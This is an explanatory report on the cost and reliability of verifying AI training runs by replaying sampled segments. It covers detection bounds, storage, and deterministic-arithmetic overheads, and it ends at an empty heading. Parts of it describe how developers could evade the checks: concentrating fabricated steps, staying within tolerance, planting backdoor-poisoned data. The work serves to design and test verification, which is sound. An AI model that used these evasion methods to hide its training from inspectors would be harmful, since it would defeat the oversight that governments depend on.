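# What it costs to check an AI training run by replaying sampled segments

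## What replaying a sample of a training run involves and how its cost is counted

Sampled replay is a way to check a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. During training, the developer keeps a detailed record of the computation. Later, an inspector picks a few short stretches of the run at random, reruns them from saved starting points and compares the results with the record. If they match, the inspector gains some confidence in the whole record, at a fraction of the cost of repeating a run that may have used thousands of chips for months.

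The likely users of re-execution are governments that set rules for large training runs or sign agreements about them. Such rules might limit the total computation, exclude certain training data or require a report before a run begins. A developer's report may be false, and re-execution gives inspectors a way to check the declared run (the training run as the developer describes it to them) against what the chips actually did. Whether developers and governments would accept re-execution depends largely on its cost.

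### Steps, checkpoints and commitments

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Each adjustment is an optimizer step. The training program takes a batch, which is the portion of the training data for that step, and measures how wrong the model's predictions on it are. It then works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the error. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the plain form of the rule as

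*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η ∇*L*ᵢ₋₁

where *W*ᵢ stands for the weights after step *i*, *L* for the average error over the batch, ∇*L* for its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Training is a long chain of these steps. Anyone who holds the state of the run at step 500,000, together with the next batch, can work out what step 500,001 should have produced, without knowing anything about the first 499,999.

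Resuming training exactly requires more than the weights. Most large models use a more elaborate rule than the one above, such as Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. Without those averages, the next step comes out wrong. The training state is everything a program needs to resume exactly: the weights, the optimizer values, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at one step. A segment is the set of steps from one checkpoint the developer keeps for inspection to the next, and the segment length, *L*, is the number of those steps.

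A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer that gives the inspector the hash of a checkpoint therefore commits to that checkpoint without disclosing its weights, and can no longer swap in another one without detection.

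### Why two honest runs differ

Rounding complicates the comparison between a replay and the record. Chips store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from the left, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

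A training step sums very many such terms, many of them across chips. If the program adds partial results in the order they arrive, that order can change from one execution to the next. It also changes with the software and with how the developer divides the work among chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what a record must contain for exact replay: the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each pass through the model. The developer must also avoid arithmetic whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

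Each rounding difference is tiny, but every step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences carry over into later steps. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that even two repetitions of the same sequence of updates would gradually diverge because of hardware-level noise.

An inspector can allow for this by setting a tolerance, which is the largest reproduction error they will accept. The reproduction error is the distance between the replayed weights and the recorded weights at the end of an honest segment. Jia and colleagues say that the inspector has to calibrate the tolerance beforehand, because it depends on the hardware, the model's architecture, the data, the learning settings and the interval between checkpoints. Their rule of thumb is the average size of a few updates. Alternatively, the developer can make training deterministic,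 so that repeating it on the same kind of hardware and software gives identical bits. The inspector then needs no tolerance, and a cheat can't pass off a discrepancy as reproduction error, but the developer may have to accept slower arithmetic.

### One inspection from start to finish

Starting at the first step, the developer saves a checkpoint every *L* steps and logs which data went into each batch, along with the learning rate, random seeds and software versions. The inspector also needs to check the starting weights, because a developer could present a model it had already trained as a fresh random start. Jia and colleagues test statistically whether the initial weights come from the claimed random distribution. Shavit proposes that the developer generate them from a short seed with a known generator, so that the inspector can rerun it.

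As the record grows, the developer commits to it by sending hashes to the inspector, and keeps the files. It must do this before learning which segments the inspector will check, because otherwise it could prepare those few honestly and invent the others. Shavit suggests committing to the settings and the data batches before training starts, when the developer cannot yet know what weights will result, but notes that this does not carry over easily to online reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance.

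After receiving the hashes, the inspector draws *k* segments at random, where *k* is the sample size. For each one, the developer provides the opening checkpoint, the batches and the settings, and the inspector hashes them to confirm that they are the files the developer committed to. A developer is unlikely to send its weights and data to a foreign government, so Shavit proposes doing this in a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both parties trust and that has no connection to the outside. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same chips, and instead proposes that each party run its own machines inside the developer's facility and that a result be released only if the machines agree.

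The inspector then loads the opening checkpoint, runs *L* steps and compares the result with the closing checkpoint. Cankaya adds that the machine doing the heavy computation should never receive the recorded answer, since a compromised machine could return that answer without doing the work.

In Cankaya's scheme, a developer fails outright if it cannot produce a file matching its hash. If a replay's result is not close enough to the recorded one, the scheme calls for an investigation, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. These investigations add a cost that is hard to estimate, and a tolerance that is too tight would repeatedly subject honest developers to them.

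Most of this procedure comes from Jia and colleagues, who wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had trained a model someone else had stolen, and a company that outsources training to be able to check its contractors. Their inspector measures the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and, in each pass through the data, replays the segments where the weights moved furthest, on the theory that forgeries tend to show up there. This requires reading every checkpoint, rather than only the ones drawn, as in a random sample. A forger can also anticipate the selection rule and try to work around it, and later researchers constructed false records that passed the original check.

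Shavit applied the idea to arms control. In his proposal, firmware on AI chips occasionally saves a hash of the weights in memory, inspectors collect these hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer must account for each hash with a training record that passes replay. The chip inspections address the possibility of a second, undeclared run, which replay alone cannot. He also assumes a stronger adversary than *Proof-of-Learning* does, one that knows the true record and may spend more than the cost of the original run to fake another. He left the design of a provably secure protocol as an open problem.

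### A reference run

A reference run makes percentages easier to judge. It has 405 billion parameters (weights), takes 1,000,000 steps on 16,384 chips and costs 100 million dollars, or 100 dollars a step. These are round numbers modelled on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and are not an attempt to work out what Meta spent. At about 7 seconds a step, the run lasts 81 days and uses about 32 million chip-hours. A segment of 1,000 steps therefore accounts for 100,000 dollars and a little under two hours of the whole cluster's time.

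The price of 100 million dollars for the run is somewhat high. It works out to 3.14 dollars per chip-hour, whereas *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assumes between 1.50 and 3.00 dollars for a comparable chip. That range would put the run at 48 to 96 million dollars. The difference hardly affects the cost of replay as a share of the run's cost, since a cheaper chip-hour lowers both together. It matters more for storage, which is priced separately. A disk bill of one million dollars is 1% of the cost of a 100-million-dollar run and 2% of the cost of a 50-million-dollar one.

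The reference run trained a model from 2024, but the amount of computation it used is of the same order as for many current frontier models. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of such a chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the run achieves 35% of that, the top of the range they assume for pre-training, it performs about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That figure includes the training that follows pre-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out. The largest models probably took more. The reference run used about four times the 10²⁵ operations at which Anthropic now recommends that regulation should begin.

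### The cost ledger

The total includes five kinds of cost, which differ in who pays them and in whether they apply to all one million steps or only to those the inspector replays.

| Cost | What the money buys | Who pays at first | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Chip time to run the drawn segments again | Inspector | Sampled steps only |
| Reproducible arithmetic | Slower operations that add numbers in a fixed order | Developer | Every step |
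| Storage | Room for checkpoints and batches until the inspection is over | Developer | Every segment, drawn or not |
| Hashing and logging | Processor time, and any pauses in training, to write and commit to the record | Developer | Every step or every checkpoint |
| Inspector hardware | A secure cluster, its installation and its guarding | Inspector | Neither; largely fixed in advance |

Because the inspector chooses segments only after training ends, the developer has to treat every step as one that might be replayed. If reproducible arithmetic slows training by 1%, it adds one dollar to each step and one million dollars to the reference run, as much as replaying 10,000 steps at the developer's own cost. An inspector who finds replay too expensive can draw fewer segments, but that doesn't reduce the cost of the slowdown, which the developer already paid during training.

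Shavit names three running costs: the pauses to save checkpoints and snapshots, the storage of the record, and the computation for replay. He leaves out the cost of making the arithmetic reproducible because his inspector accepts an approximate match. Anyone who requires bit-identical results must add that cost, but may spend less on other things, such as disputes about whether a small mismatch is innocent.

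The replay share is the cost of re-executing the sampled segments divided by the cost of the declared run. It depends on how many steps the inspector replays and on the replay penalty, *R*, which is the ratio of the inspector's cost per step to the developer's. The replay share can overlap with the hardware line. If the inspector rents chips by the hour, the replay share already includes the hardware cost, and a separate charge would count it twice. An inspector who has to buy a secure cluster that stands idle between inspections does have an additional expense.

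The party that first pays for the checks may not bear the cost in the end. Shavit remarks that governments could make developers bear the whole cost. Governments could also subsidize them. Neither arrangement changes the total, but an estimate that covers only one party's expenses will understate it.

### A share of what?

The cost of replay, as a percentage, can change tenfold depending on whether it is compared with the declared training run alone or with everything the developer spends on research compute. Before the declared run, developers also spend compute on smaller experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, or roughly 500 million dollars out of 5 billion. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and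 12.3%. These estimates have wide margins, and leaving out a single family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. They also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending. It still seems safe to say that final runs are the smaller part of the total.

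More recent figures show that a single run can be a small part of a developer's budget. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 8.9 billion dollars, most of it for research and development. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars for the third quarter alone. The reference run would be about 1% of that quarter's spending.

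A developer that wants inspection to look affordable can report its cost as a share of everything the developer spends. With OpenAI's 2024 figures, an overhead of 2% on the final runs comes to 10 million dollars, or 0.2% of research compute. That comparison is fair if inspection covers only the final runs, but it might cover more. In Shavit's design, the developer must keep records for every run that a sampled chip took part in, large or small, because without a record the inspector cannot tell a minor experiment from a piece of a forbidden run. If the same 2% applies to all 5 billion dollars of research compute, the cost is 100 million dollars, or 20% of the cost of the final runs. The overhead and the spending it is compared with have to cover the same activity, so for a check on one declared run, the natural base is the cost of that run.

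Gross and added cost can also differ widely. Gross cost includes everything the inspection uses, while added cost includes only what the developer would not have done anyway. Developers save checkpoints during large runs regardless, because a hardware fault would otherwise destroy all the work so far. Jia and colleagues rely on this when they describe checkpointing as a common part of training that "adds limited overhead". If the reference run pauses for 7 seconds every 1,000 steps to save its state, the gross cost is 0.1% of the run, or 100,000 dollars. The added cost is zero if the developer would have saved at those same steps anyway.

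Inspections add to the cost of storing checkpoints. For fault recovery, a developer needs only the latest one or two and can overwrite the rest, but an inspector who samples at random needs all of them. Shavit expects each checkpoint to take up terabytes, and the space required grows with their number. Hashing is also an added cost for most developers, as is saving checkpoints more often than fault recovery requires. Added cost is the right measure for deciding whether to introduce inspections, but it depends on a guess about what developers would otherwise do, so the gross cost is worth reporting too.

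### What people have called affordable

Shavit observes that developers would find it much easier to comply with an overhead of 1% on each dollar of training compute than with one of 20%, though these figures are illustrative and he measured neither. Overhead matters to him because he reads the history of arms control as suggesting that the strictest verification measures may make states less likely to comply. He recommends looking for cheaper, less exact checks that could trigger an expensive one when something looks wrong.

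Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing "below 10%, ideally below 1%" of what the monitored hardware costs, though he adds that huge costs would be sensible if they averted a catastrophe. As a share of a single run's hardware cost, the figure can be higher. The reference run occupies its chips for 81 days, about one eighteenth of a four-year working life. Equipment worth 1% of the cluster therefore comes to 1% of the run's hardware cost if every run over those four years shares it, and to about 18% if this run alone pays for it.

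On the reference run, read simply as shares of its cost, the two limits are 10 million dollars and 1 million.

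## Computing the share of the run that is re-executed

An inspector who draws *k* segments of *L* steps each re-executes *k* × *L* steps. If the declared run had *N* steps, and a replayed step costs the inspector *R* times what it cost the developer, then

replay share = *R* × *k* × *L* / *N*

On the reference run, 29 segments of 200 steps total 5,800 of the 1,000,000 steps. If the inspector can run a step as cheaply as the developer did (*R* = 1), the replay share is 0.58%, or $580,000, which is within the stricter of Cankaya's two limits. If the inspector has slower chips, or a cluster too small to run the model efficiently, *R* might be 10. The same 29 segments would then cost $5.8 million, or 5.8% of the run, which is within only the looser limit.

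The record determines *N*, and the checkpoint spacing determines *L*. The inspector chooses *k* based on how small a falsehood they want to catch.

### How many segments to draw

Suppose the developer fabricated a share *s* of the segments, and replay exposes any fabricated segment that the inspector draws. One draw misses with probability 1 − *s*, so *k* draws all miss with probability at most (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, derive this bound for a scheme in which one scientist checks another's training run. For a 95% chance of detection, the probability of missing must be no more than 0.05, which requires

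*k* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *s*)

A 95% chance of detection takes 29 draws if the developer fabricated 10% of the segments, 299 if it fabricated 1%, and 2,995 if it fabricated 0.1%. When the fabricated share *s* is small, the number of draws is close to 3/*s*. Raising the chance of detection adds far fewer draws than looking for a smaller fabricated share. If 10% of the segments are fabricated, a 99% chance takes 44 draws instead of 29.

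On the reference run, 2,995 segments of 200 steps would be 60% of all the steps. The bound overstates the need here, because the inspector never draws the same segment twice, and after many draws few honest segments are left. The exact rule is in Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, who propose a way for customers to audit the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that they buy from cloud companies. If *b* of *M* segments are false, the chance that all *k* draws miss is

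(*M* − *b*)/*M* × (*M* − *b* − 1)/(*M* − 1) × … , with *k* factors.

The reference run has 5,000 segments of 200 steps, so 0.1% fabrication means five false segments. The exact rule then requires 2,253 draws, or 45% of the run, which would cost 45 million dollars even with *R* = 1. If 10% of the segments are false, the correction is negligible and the inspector still needs 29 draws. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it equals the fraction of the run that the inspector replays, so a sample of 29 would find it 0.58% of the time.

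The 95% target is a convention. Shavit assumes a developer that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant, and a severe penalty may deter such a developer at much lower odds of detection. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the trade-off between odds and penalties for companies that hire a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor posts a deposit and loses it if an audit fails. In the paper's example, auditing 10% of the run instead of 1% raises the auditors' cost from $1.24 to $12.40 and lowers the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable from $2,436 to $256. No deposit seems likely to deter a state that expects a military advantage from a hidden model, so treaty inspectors would probably want the higher odds of detection.

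### Consecutive and scattered false steps

The bound is expressed in false segments, but a developer can spread the same number of false steps over few segments or many. In the reference run, 1,000 false steps are 0.1% of the total. If they are consecutive and start at a checkpoint, they fill five segments of 200 steps and leave the other 4,995 clean. If the developer scatters them at random, each segment has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

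If false steps are scattered through the run and make up a share *q* of it, a segment of *L* steps contains no false steps with probability (1 − *q*)*ᴸ*, and *k* segments contain none with probability (1 − *q*)*ᵏᴸ*. For a given *q*, the chance of sampling a false step therefore depends only on the total number of steps replayed. When *q* = 0.1%, the inspector has to replay about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of including at least one false step, whether in 15 segments of 200 steps or 3 segments of 1,000.

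| Segment length | Draws needed, false steps consecutive | Share of run replayed | Draws needed, false steps scattered | Share of run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,990 | 0.3% | 2,990 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 2,781 | 14% | 60 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 2,253 | 45% | 15 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 3 | 0.3% |

Each row gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of catching the same 1,000 false steps. When the false steps are consecutive, the number of draws stays near 3,000 until the sample uses up a large part of the run. Each draw re-executes *L* steps, so the computation grows with segment length. Catching a developer that fabricated 10% of the run takes 29 draws at any of these lengths. The computation is then exactly proportional to segment length, at 0.15% of the run for 50-step segments, 0.58% for 200 and 2.9% for 1,000.

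The figures for scattered steps assume that one false step is still detectable at the end of its segment. This holds if training is deterministic. If the inspector allows a tolerance, the effect of one false step must be distinguishable from the reproduction error of several hundred honest ones. Su and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model. Their attacker pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers, keeping each change small enough to pass an inspector who compares weights. The attack changed none of the targeted answers when segments were one step long, 31% of them at 400 steps and all of them at 2,000. When the inspector instead compared gradients at the end of the segment, the attack failed at every segment length.

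Jin and colleagues point out that a developer that knows the inspector samples at random will group its false steps together. How tightly it can group them depends on what it wants to hide. Skipping training to save money is worthwhile only on a large scale, since 0.1% of the reference run costs $100,000, and a small sample is most likely to catch large-scale skipping. Training on secret data can take up much less of a run. Jin and colleagues cite an attack that planted a hidden trigger in a model with 1,401 poisoned examples. In their fine-tuning setup, these examples spread over at least 22 blocks of four steps, and checking a tenth of the relevant blocks finds the attack about 90% of the time. A frontier run may put thousands of sequences into each batch, so the same examples could fit into one or two steps. It is unclear whether the attack would still work if it were that concentrated,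 but if it did, sampled replay would almost certainly miss it.

Segments of a single step would require keeping a million checkpoints, even though they appear best in the table. They would also add overhead that the formula leaves out, because for every segment, whatever its length, the inspector has to fetch and load a checkpoint, verify its hashes and set up the comparison. Su and colleagues modelled a million-step run in which five inspectors each replay 5% of the steps. To replay the same number of steps, the inspectors needed 4.58 hours with 2,000-step segments and 336.75 hours with single-step segments. These figures imply about 24 seconds for each segment opened and 0.3 seconds for each step replayed, so opening a segment takes as long as replaying about 75 steps. When the developer's work on commitments is included, training and verification together cost 1.14 times as much as unverified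 training with the longer segments and 16.5 times as much with single steps.

The experiment trained only 25 million weights on one consumer graphics card, so the ratio of 75 will not carry over to a run on 16,384 chips. A fuller formula would still add *k* times the overhead of opening a segment, which requires loading terabytes of data on a frontier model.

### SciCheck's measurements

Nguyen and colleagues provide a direct test of the basic formula on very small models. They trained three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: a classifier for particle-physics data, an image network that distinguishes cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild pictures of handwritten digits. After each run, the inspector replayed ten segments of 50 steps. The table shows the times for the models with 300,000 parameters. The step counts follow from the size of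 each dataset, the batch size of 128 and the 25 passes through the data.

| Network | Steps in the run | Retraining (seconds) | Replaying ten segments (seconds) | Measured share | Share from the formula, *R* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics classifier | 33,200 | 24.8 | 0.38 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Image network | 4,150 | 7.0 | 0.88 | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Autoencoder | 9,960 | 6.2 | 0.34 | 5.5% | 5.0% |

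The measured shares are 1.02 to 1.09 times the calculated ones, so *R* was close to 1, as expected when the inspector and the developer use the same single chip and the checkpoints are tiny. This confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of what *R* would be for a model spread over thousands of chips. The shares are large only because the runs are short. Ten segments of 50 steps would be 0.05% of a million-step run.

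The detection rates also roughly followed the bound. In one test, a cheating scientist stopped training early and submitted the last genuine checkpoint for every remaining step. Under the bound, at most 35% of such runs pass ten draws if 10% of the run is missing, 3% if 30% is missing and 0.1% if half is missing. The observed pass rates were 31 to 49%, 2 to 4% and zero, respectively, depending on the network. The highest rate came from the image network, where 22 of 45 runs passed. Nguyen and colleagues found that 21 of these passed by luck, because none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment.

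The other run passed even though the inspector drew a false segment, which is more worrying. The scientist had trained honestly for the segment's first 35 steps and skipped only the last 15. The error was 0.58 of the distance the weights had moved during the segment, within the tolerance of 0.65. Inspectors need a tolerance because chips do not reproduce this network's arithmetic exactly, and the tolerances they set for it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. If replaying a false segment exposes it only half the time, the inspector needs 59 draws instead of 29 to catch a run with 10% of its segments fabricated.

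The bound also requires that the draws stay secret until the scientist has committed to the whole run. To save storage, SciCheck reveals some of them after each pass through the data, so that the scientist can delete the checkpoints that were not requested. After seeing ten draws, the scientist knows that the rest of the run won't be checked and can fabricate it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently, with a fixed probability, so that the scientist can't infer later draws from earlier ones.

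### The cost of a reference model

Although replay took less than a second, the complete verification took 51.6, 12.0 and 14.6 seconds for the three networks in the table. Across all model sizes, it took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as long as retraining. The inspector spent the largest share of that time training a comparison model on part of the same data, for as many steps as the scientist did. SciCheck uses that model to estimate the statistics of honest gradients and to set the tolerance for replay. The total also includes fitting a statistical detector to those gradients, setting the tolerance and checking the submitted run.

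Against the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried, replay alone was as accurate as the full procedure with its statistical check on two of the networks. It was slightly more accurate on the third, where the statistical check rejected some honest runs. No statistical detector they tried could tell a fabricated run from an honest one if the cheat copied genuine statistics and added a little noise.

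A scheme that needs a full-length comparison run uses at least 100% of the declared run's compute before the inspector samples any segments. Inspectors can spread that compute over many checks if the runs they check share the same design. Frontier runs differ in size, data and architecture, so each would need its own comparison run. For the reference run, that would cost another 100 million dollars.

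Setting the tolerance takes much less computation. Su and colleagues train honestly for a short stretch, for example five segments, repeat it on different kinds of chip and record how far the gradients differ. In their tests, limits set on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. For deployment they make the limits three times looser. With those limits, the highest rate of wrongful rejection they saw was 1.1%, after switching to a different dataset. Each time the inspector runs five 200-step segments, the computation equals 0.1% of the reference run.

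Even a low rate of false alarms matters when the sample is large, because each false alarm brings an investigation. If replay wrongly rejects one honest segment in 1,000, an inspector who draws 29 segments will flag an honest developer about 3% of the time, and an inspector who draws 2,253 will flag one about 90% of the time.

### Cheaper tests that replace some replay

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. Their test relies on a language model briefly overfitting to text it has just trained on. For any piece of training text, the inspector computes the average loss on text held out from training minus the loss on that piece. The difference should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment in which the developer says it used the text, and then fade. The inspector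 only has to run the model, without updating any weights, which they assume takes a third as much compute as training. They estimate that testing 1% of the data from each segment would take 1.3% of the compute used in the original run.

That is 1.3 million dollars on the reference run, more than twice the cost of replaying 29 segments at *R* = 1. But the test covers every segment, which replay could do only by repeating the whole run. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the test detected invented checkpoints, runs stitched together from two others, and cases where a developer had left out some of the declared data.

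The test cannot detect added data, because the inspector cannot look for text the developer never mentioned. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the test did not detect it, but the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the addition. A developer could hide the unusual movement by leaving out some declared data at the same time. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments.

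Later work has confirmed this weakness. When Su and colleagues adapted the test to their own setting, the attacker changed 86% of the targeted answers, the same share as with no check. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also found that the test could not reliably detect added text.

Two newer methods test whether one model descends from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models retain recent training examples better than older ones. It measures the probability a model assigns to each text in a sample of the training data, then correlates these probabilities with the order in which training used the texts. An unrelated model should show no correlation, so the odds of a false match can be calculated exactly. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion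 parameters, those odds were about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) needs no data because it compares patterns in the weights. On small networks and GPT-2, its score perfectly separated modified copies of a model from independently trained ones.

Such tests could link a model in use to the declared run even if the developer has since modified the model and its hash no longer matches the record. They do not replace replay, because a model that descends from the declared run can still have been trained on undeclared data.

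Other proposals keep replay but reduce the computation per draw or target the draws better. Jin and colleagues divide a model's layers into groups, so one draw re-executes a single group for a few steps. With eight groups of equal size, a draw takes about an eighth of the computation. If the developer skipped whole steps, every group is affected, so the smaller draw is just as likely to find the problem. If the developer tampered with only one group, the inspector needs roughly eight times as many draws, which cancels the saving. The developer also has to record the values passing between groups at every step, which slowed the training of two language models by 11 to 36%. Targeting the draws helps more when the inspector knows what to look for. Against a developer that poisoned 10% of the training data, checking 20% of all blocks gave a 36% chance of detection, while checking 10% of the blocks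 that read the data gave 98%.

Choi and colleagues suggest shifting part of the work to the developer. The inspector names a segment, the developer retrains it while saving checkpoints closer together, and the inspector replays one of the shorter pieces. If even that piece takes too much compute to replay, they repeat the process. This helps an inspector with little hardware, but it increases the total compute because the developer also re-executes the whole segment.

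Liu and Sharma use segments of one step without storing a checkpoint for each. At every step, their system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result. This sketch links the end of one step to the beginning of the next. The system then replays about 1% of the steps on the developer's own chips while the training state is still available. Each false step that replay would expose has a 1% chance of being replayed, so the system has a 95% chance of detecting at least one if there are 299 of them, wherever they fall in the run. In the reference run, 299 steps are 0.03% of the total. With segments of 200 steps, replaying the same share of the run would catch 299 consecutive false steps only about 2 to 3% of the time.

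The guarantee is weaker for a change designed to leave the sketch unaltered. On each replayed step, the system directly compares only one randomly chosen weight, so it finds such a change only if that weight differs. Liu and Sharma tried and failed to construct harmful changes of this kind in a model with 100 million parameters.

Liu and Sharma's system also costs much more than replaying 1% of the steps. It slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by up to 19%, and the same slowdown would add $19 million to the reference run. The system also relies on the developer being unable to alter or imitate a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what the system was built for, but a government's hackers would have the means and the motive to break the system.

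## The cost of making training reproducible

Reproducible arithmetic slows every step of the declared run, so it can easily cost more than replay. A slowdown of only 0.58% costs the developer of the reference run $580,000, as much as replaying 29 segments of 200 steps at *R* = 1. Each 1% of slowdown also adds about 19 hours to an 81-day run, and a developer racing competitors may mind the delay more than the expense.

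AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, distinguishes seeded runs from bitwise-deterministic ones. A seeded run fixes the random seeds and the configuration, which adds little overhead. Making a run bitwise-deterministic, so that it produces identical bits each time, slows training because the program has to use fixed-order arithmetic and turn off autotuning, in which the software tries several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest.

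A developer can make an exact replay possible in three ways:

- train deterministically, so that an inspector with the same kind of chip and the same software gets the same bits
- use arithmetic that gives the same bits on every kind of chip
- log how it rounded doubtful numbers, so that a different chip can round them the same way

An inspector who accepts a tolerance needs none of these.

### Deterministic training on matching chips

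The most detailed measurements come from Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They propose that developers prove cryptographically that sampled steps are correct, which also requires exact repetition. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips, with and without determinism. They chose a deterministic version of each operation individually instead of using the global deterministic setting in PyTorch, the most common training software.

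| Sequence length (tokens) | Ordinary step (milliseconds) | Deterministic step (milliseconds) | Overhead | Added cost on the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 | 540.3 | 1.6% | $1.6 million |
| 4,096 | 999.1 | 1,038.0 | 3.9% | $3.9 million |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 | 1,222.0 | 8.2% | $8.2 million |

These amounts are 3 to 14 times the cost of replaying the 29 segments. Matrix multiplication accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of the overhead, and communication between the chips adds almost nothing. Nearly all the rest comes from the backward pass of attention.

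Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the tokens before it. It matches a "query" from each token against "keys" from the earlier ones, and uses the result to combine their "values". To compute the gradients in the backward pass, FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, gives each of the chip's many processors a block of keys and values, and the processor works through the queries. Each processor can add up the gradients for its own keys and values by itself. But every block of keys that a query was matched against contributes to that query's gradient, so many processors must add to the same total.

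In the fast version, each processor adds its contribution as soon as it is ready, but in the deterministic version the processors add their contributions in a fixed order, so some have to wait. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this waiting can reduce the throughput of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9%, which makes the pass take up to 61% longer. Other operations seldom have this problem. A matrix multiplication, for example, needs a fixed order across processors only if the program divides a single sum among them, and Qiang and colleagues note that large training batches usually keep a chip busy without dividing sums this way.

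The attention overhead grows with sequence length because the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the length, while most other work grows in proportion to it. The overhead shrinks as models get larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply their 1.6 to 8.2% directly to Llama 3.1 405B, but that model has much wider layers, so matrix multiplication takes up more of its time. Counting the arithmetic suggests that, at 8,192 tokens, matching queries with keys and combining values make up about 14% of the work in the 7-billion-parameter model and about 4% in the 405-billion-parameter one. If the attention overhead shrinks in the same ratio, the 8.2% becomes about 3%, or $3 million on the reference run. Training on very long sequences would raise it again, because at 131,072 tokens attention would be about 40% of the arithmetic even in the larger model.

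### Rescheduling the attention backward pass

Much of the waiting comes from a poor schedule. A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so every query uses the first block of keys, but only the last few use the last block. In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, each processor goes through its queries from first to last. The processor with the last block of keys has only one block of queries and finishes the calculation almost at once. It then waits for all the other processors to add their contributions to the same block of queries, which they reach last.

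Qiang and colleagues' simplest remedy is to reverse the order. Every processor starts with the last block of queries, which all of them must process. The processor with the least work can then add its contribution early and move on to the next attention head (a model runs many copies of attention, called heads, side by side). In their more elaborate schedule, each processor starts at a different block of queries and all move through the blocks in a cycle, so no two add to the same total at once. Qiang and colleagues also pair the longest jobs with the shortest, so every processor does an equal amount of work.

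They compare the schedules in an idealized model with *n* processors and *m* heads, in which each block takes time *c* to compute and time *r* to add to the total. The standard deterministic schedule takes about

*m* × *n* × (*c* + *r*)

and the best one takes

*m* × (*n* + 1) × (*c* + *r*) / 2

In Qiang and colleagues' model, the new schedules make the pass nearly twice as fast when there are many processors. The gain on real chips was smaller, with a speedup of up to 1.28 times on Nvidia's H800. Qiang and colleagues say the model is a guide to better schedules and does not predict actual running times.

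The effect on a whole training step is smaller still, since only one pass gets faster. If the worst slowdown (1.61 times as long) and the best speedup (1.28 times as fast) occurred in the same setting, the deterministic pass would take 1.26 times as long as the ordinary one, and the 8.2% overhead would fall to about 4%. This is a rough guess, because the two extremes may come from different settings and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues used an older version of FlashAttention.

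### Sums across chips

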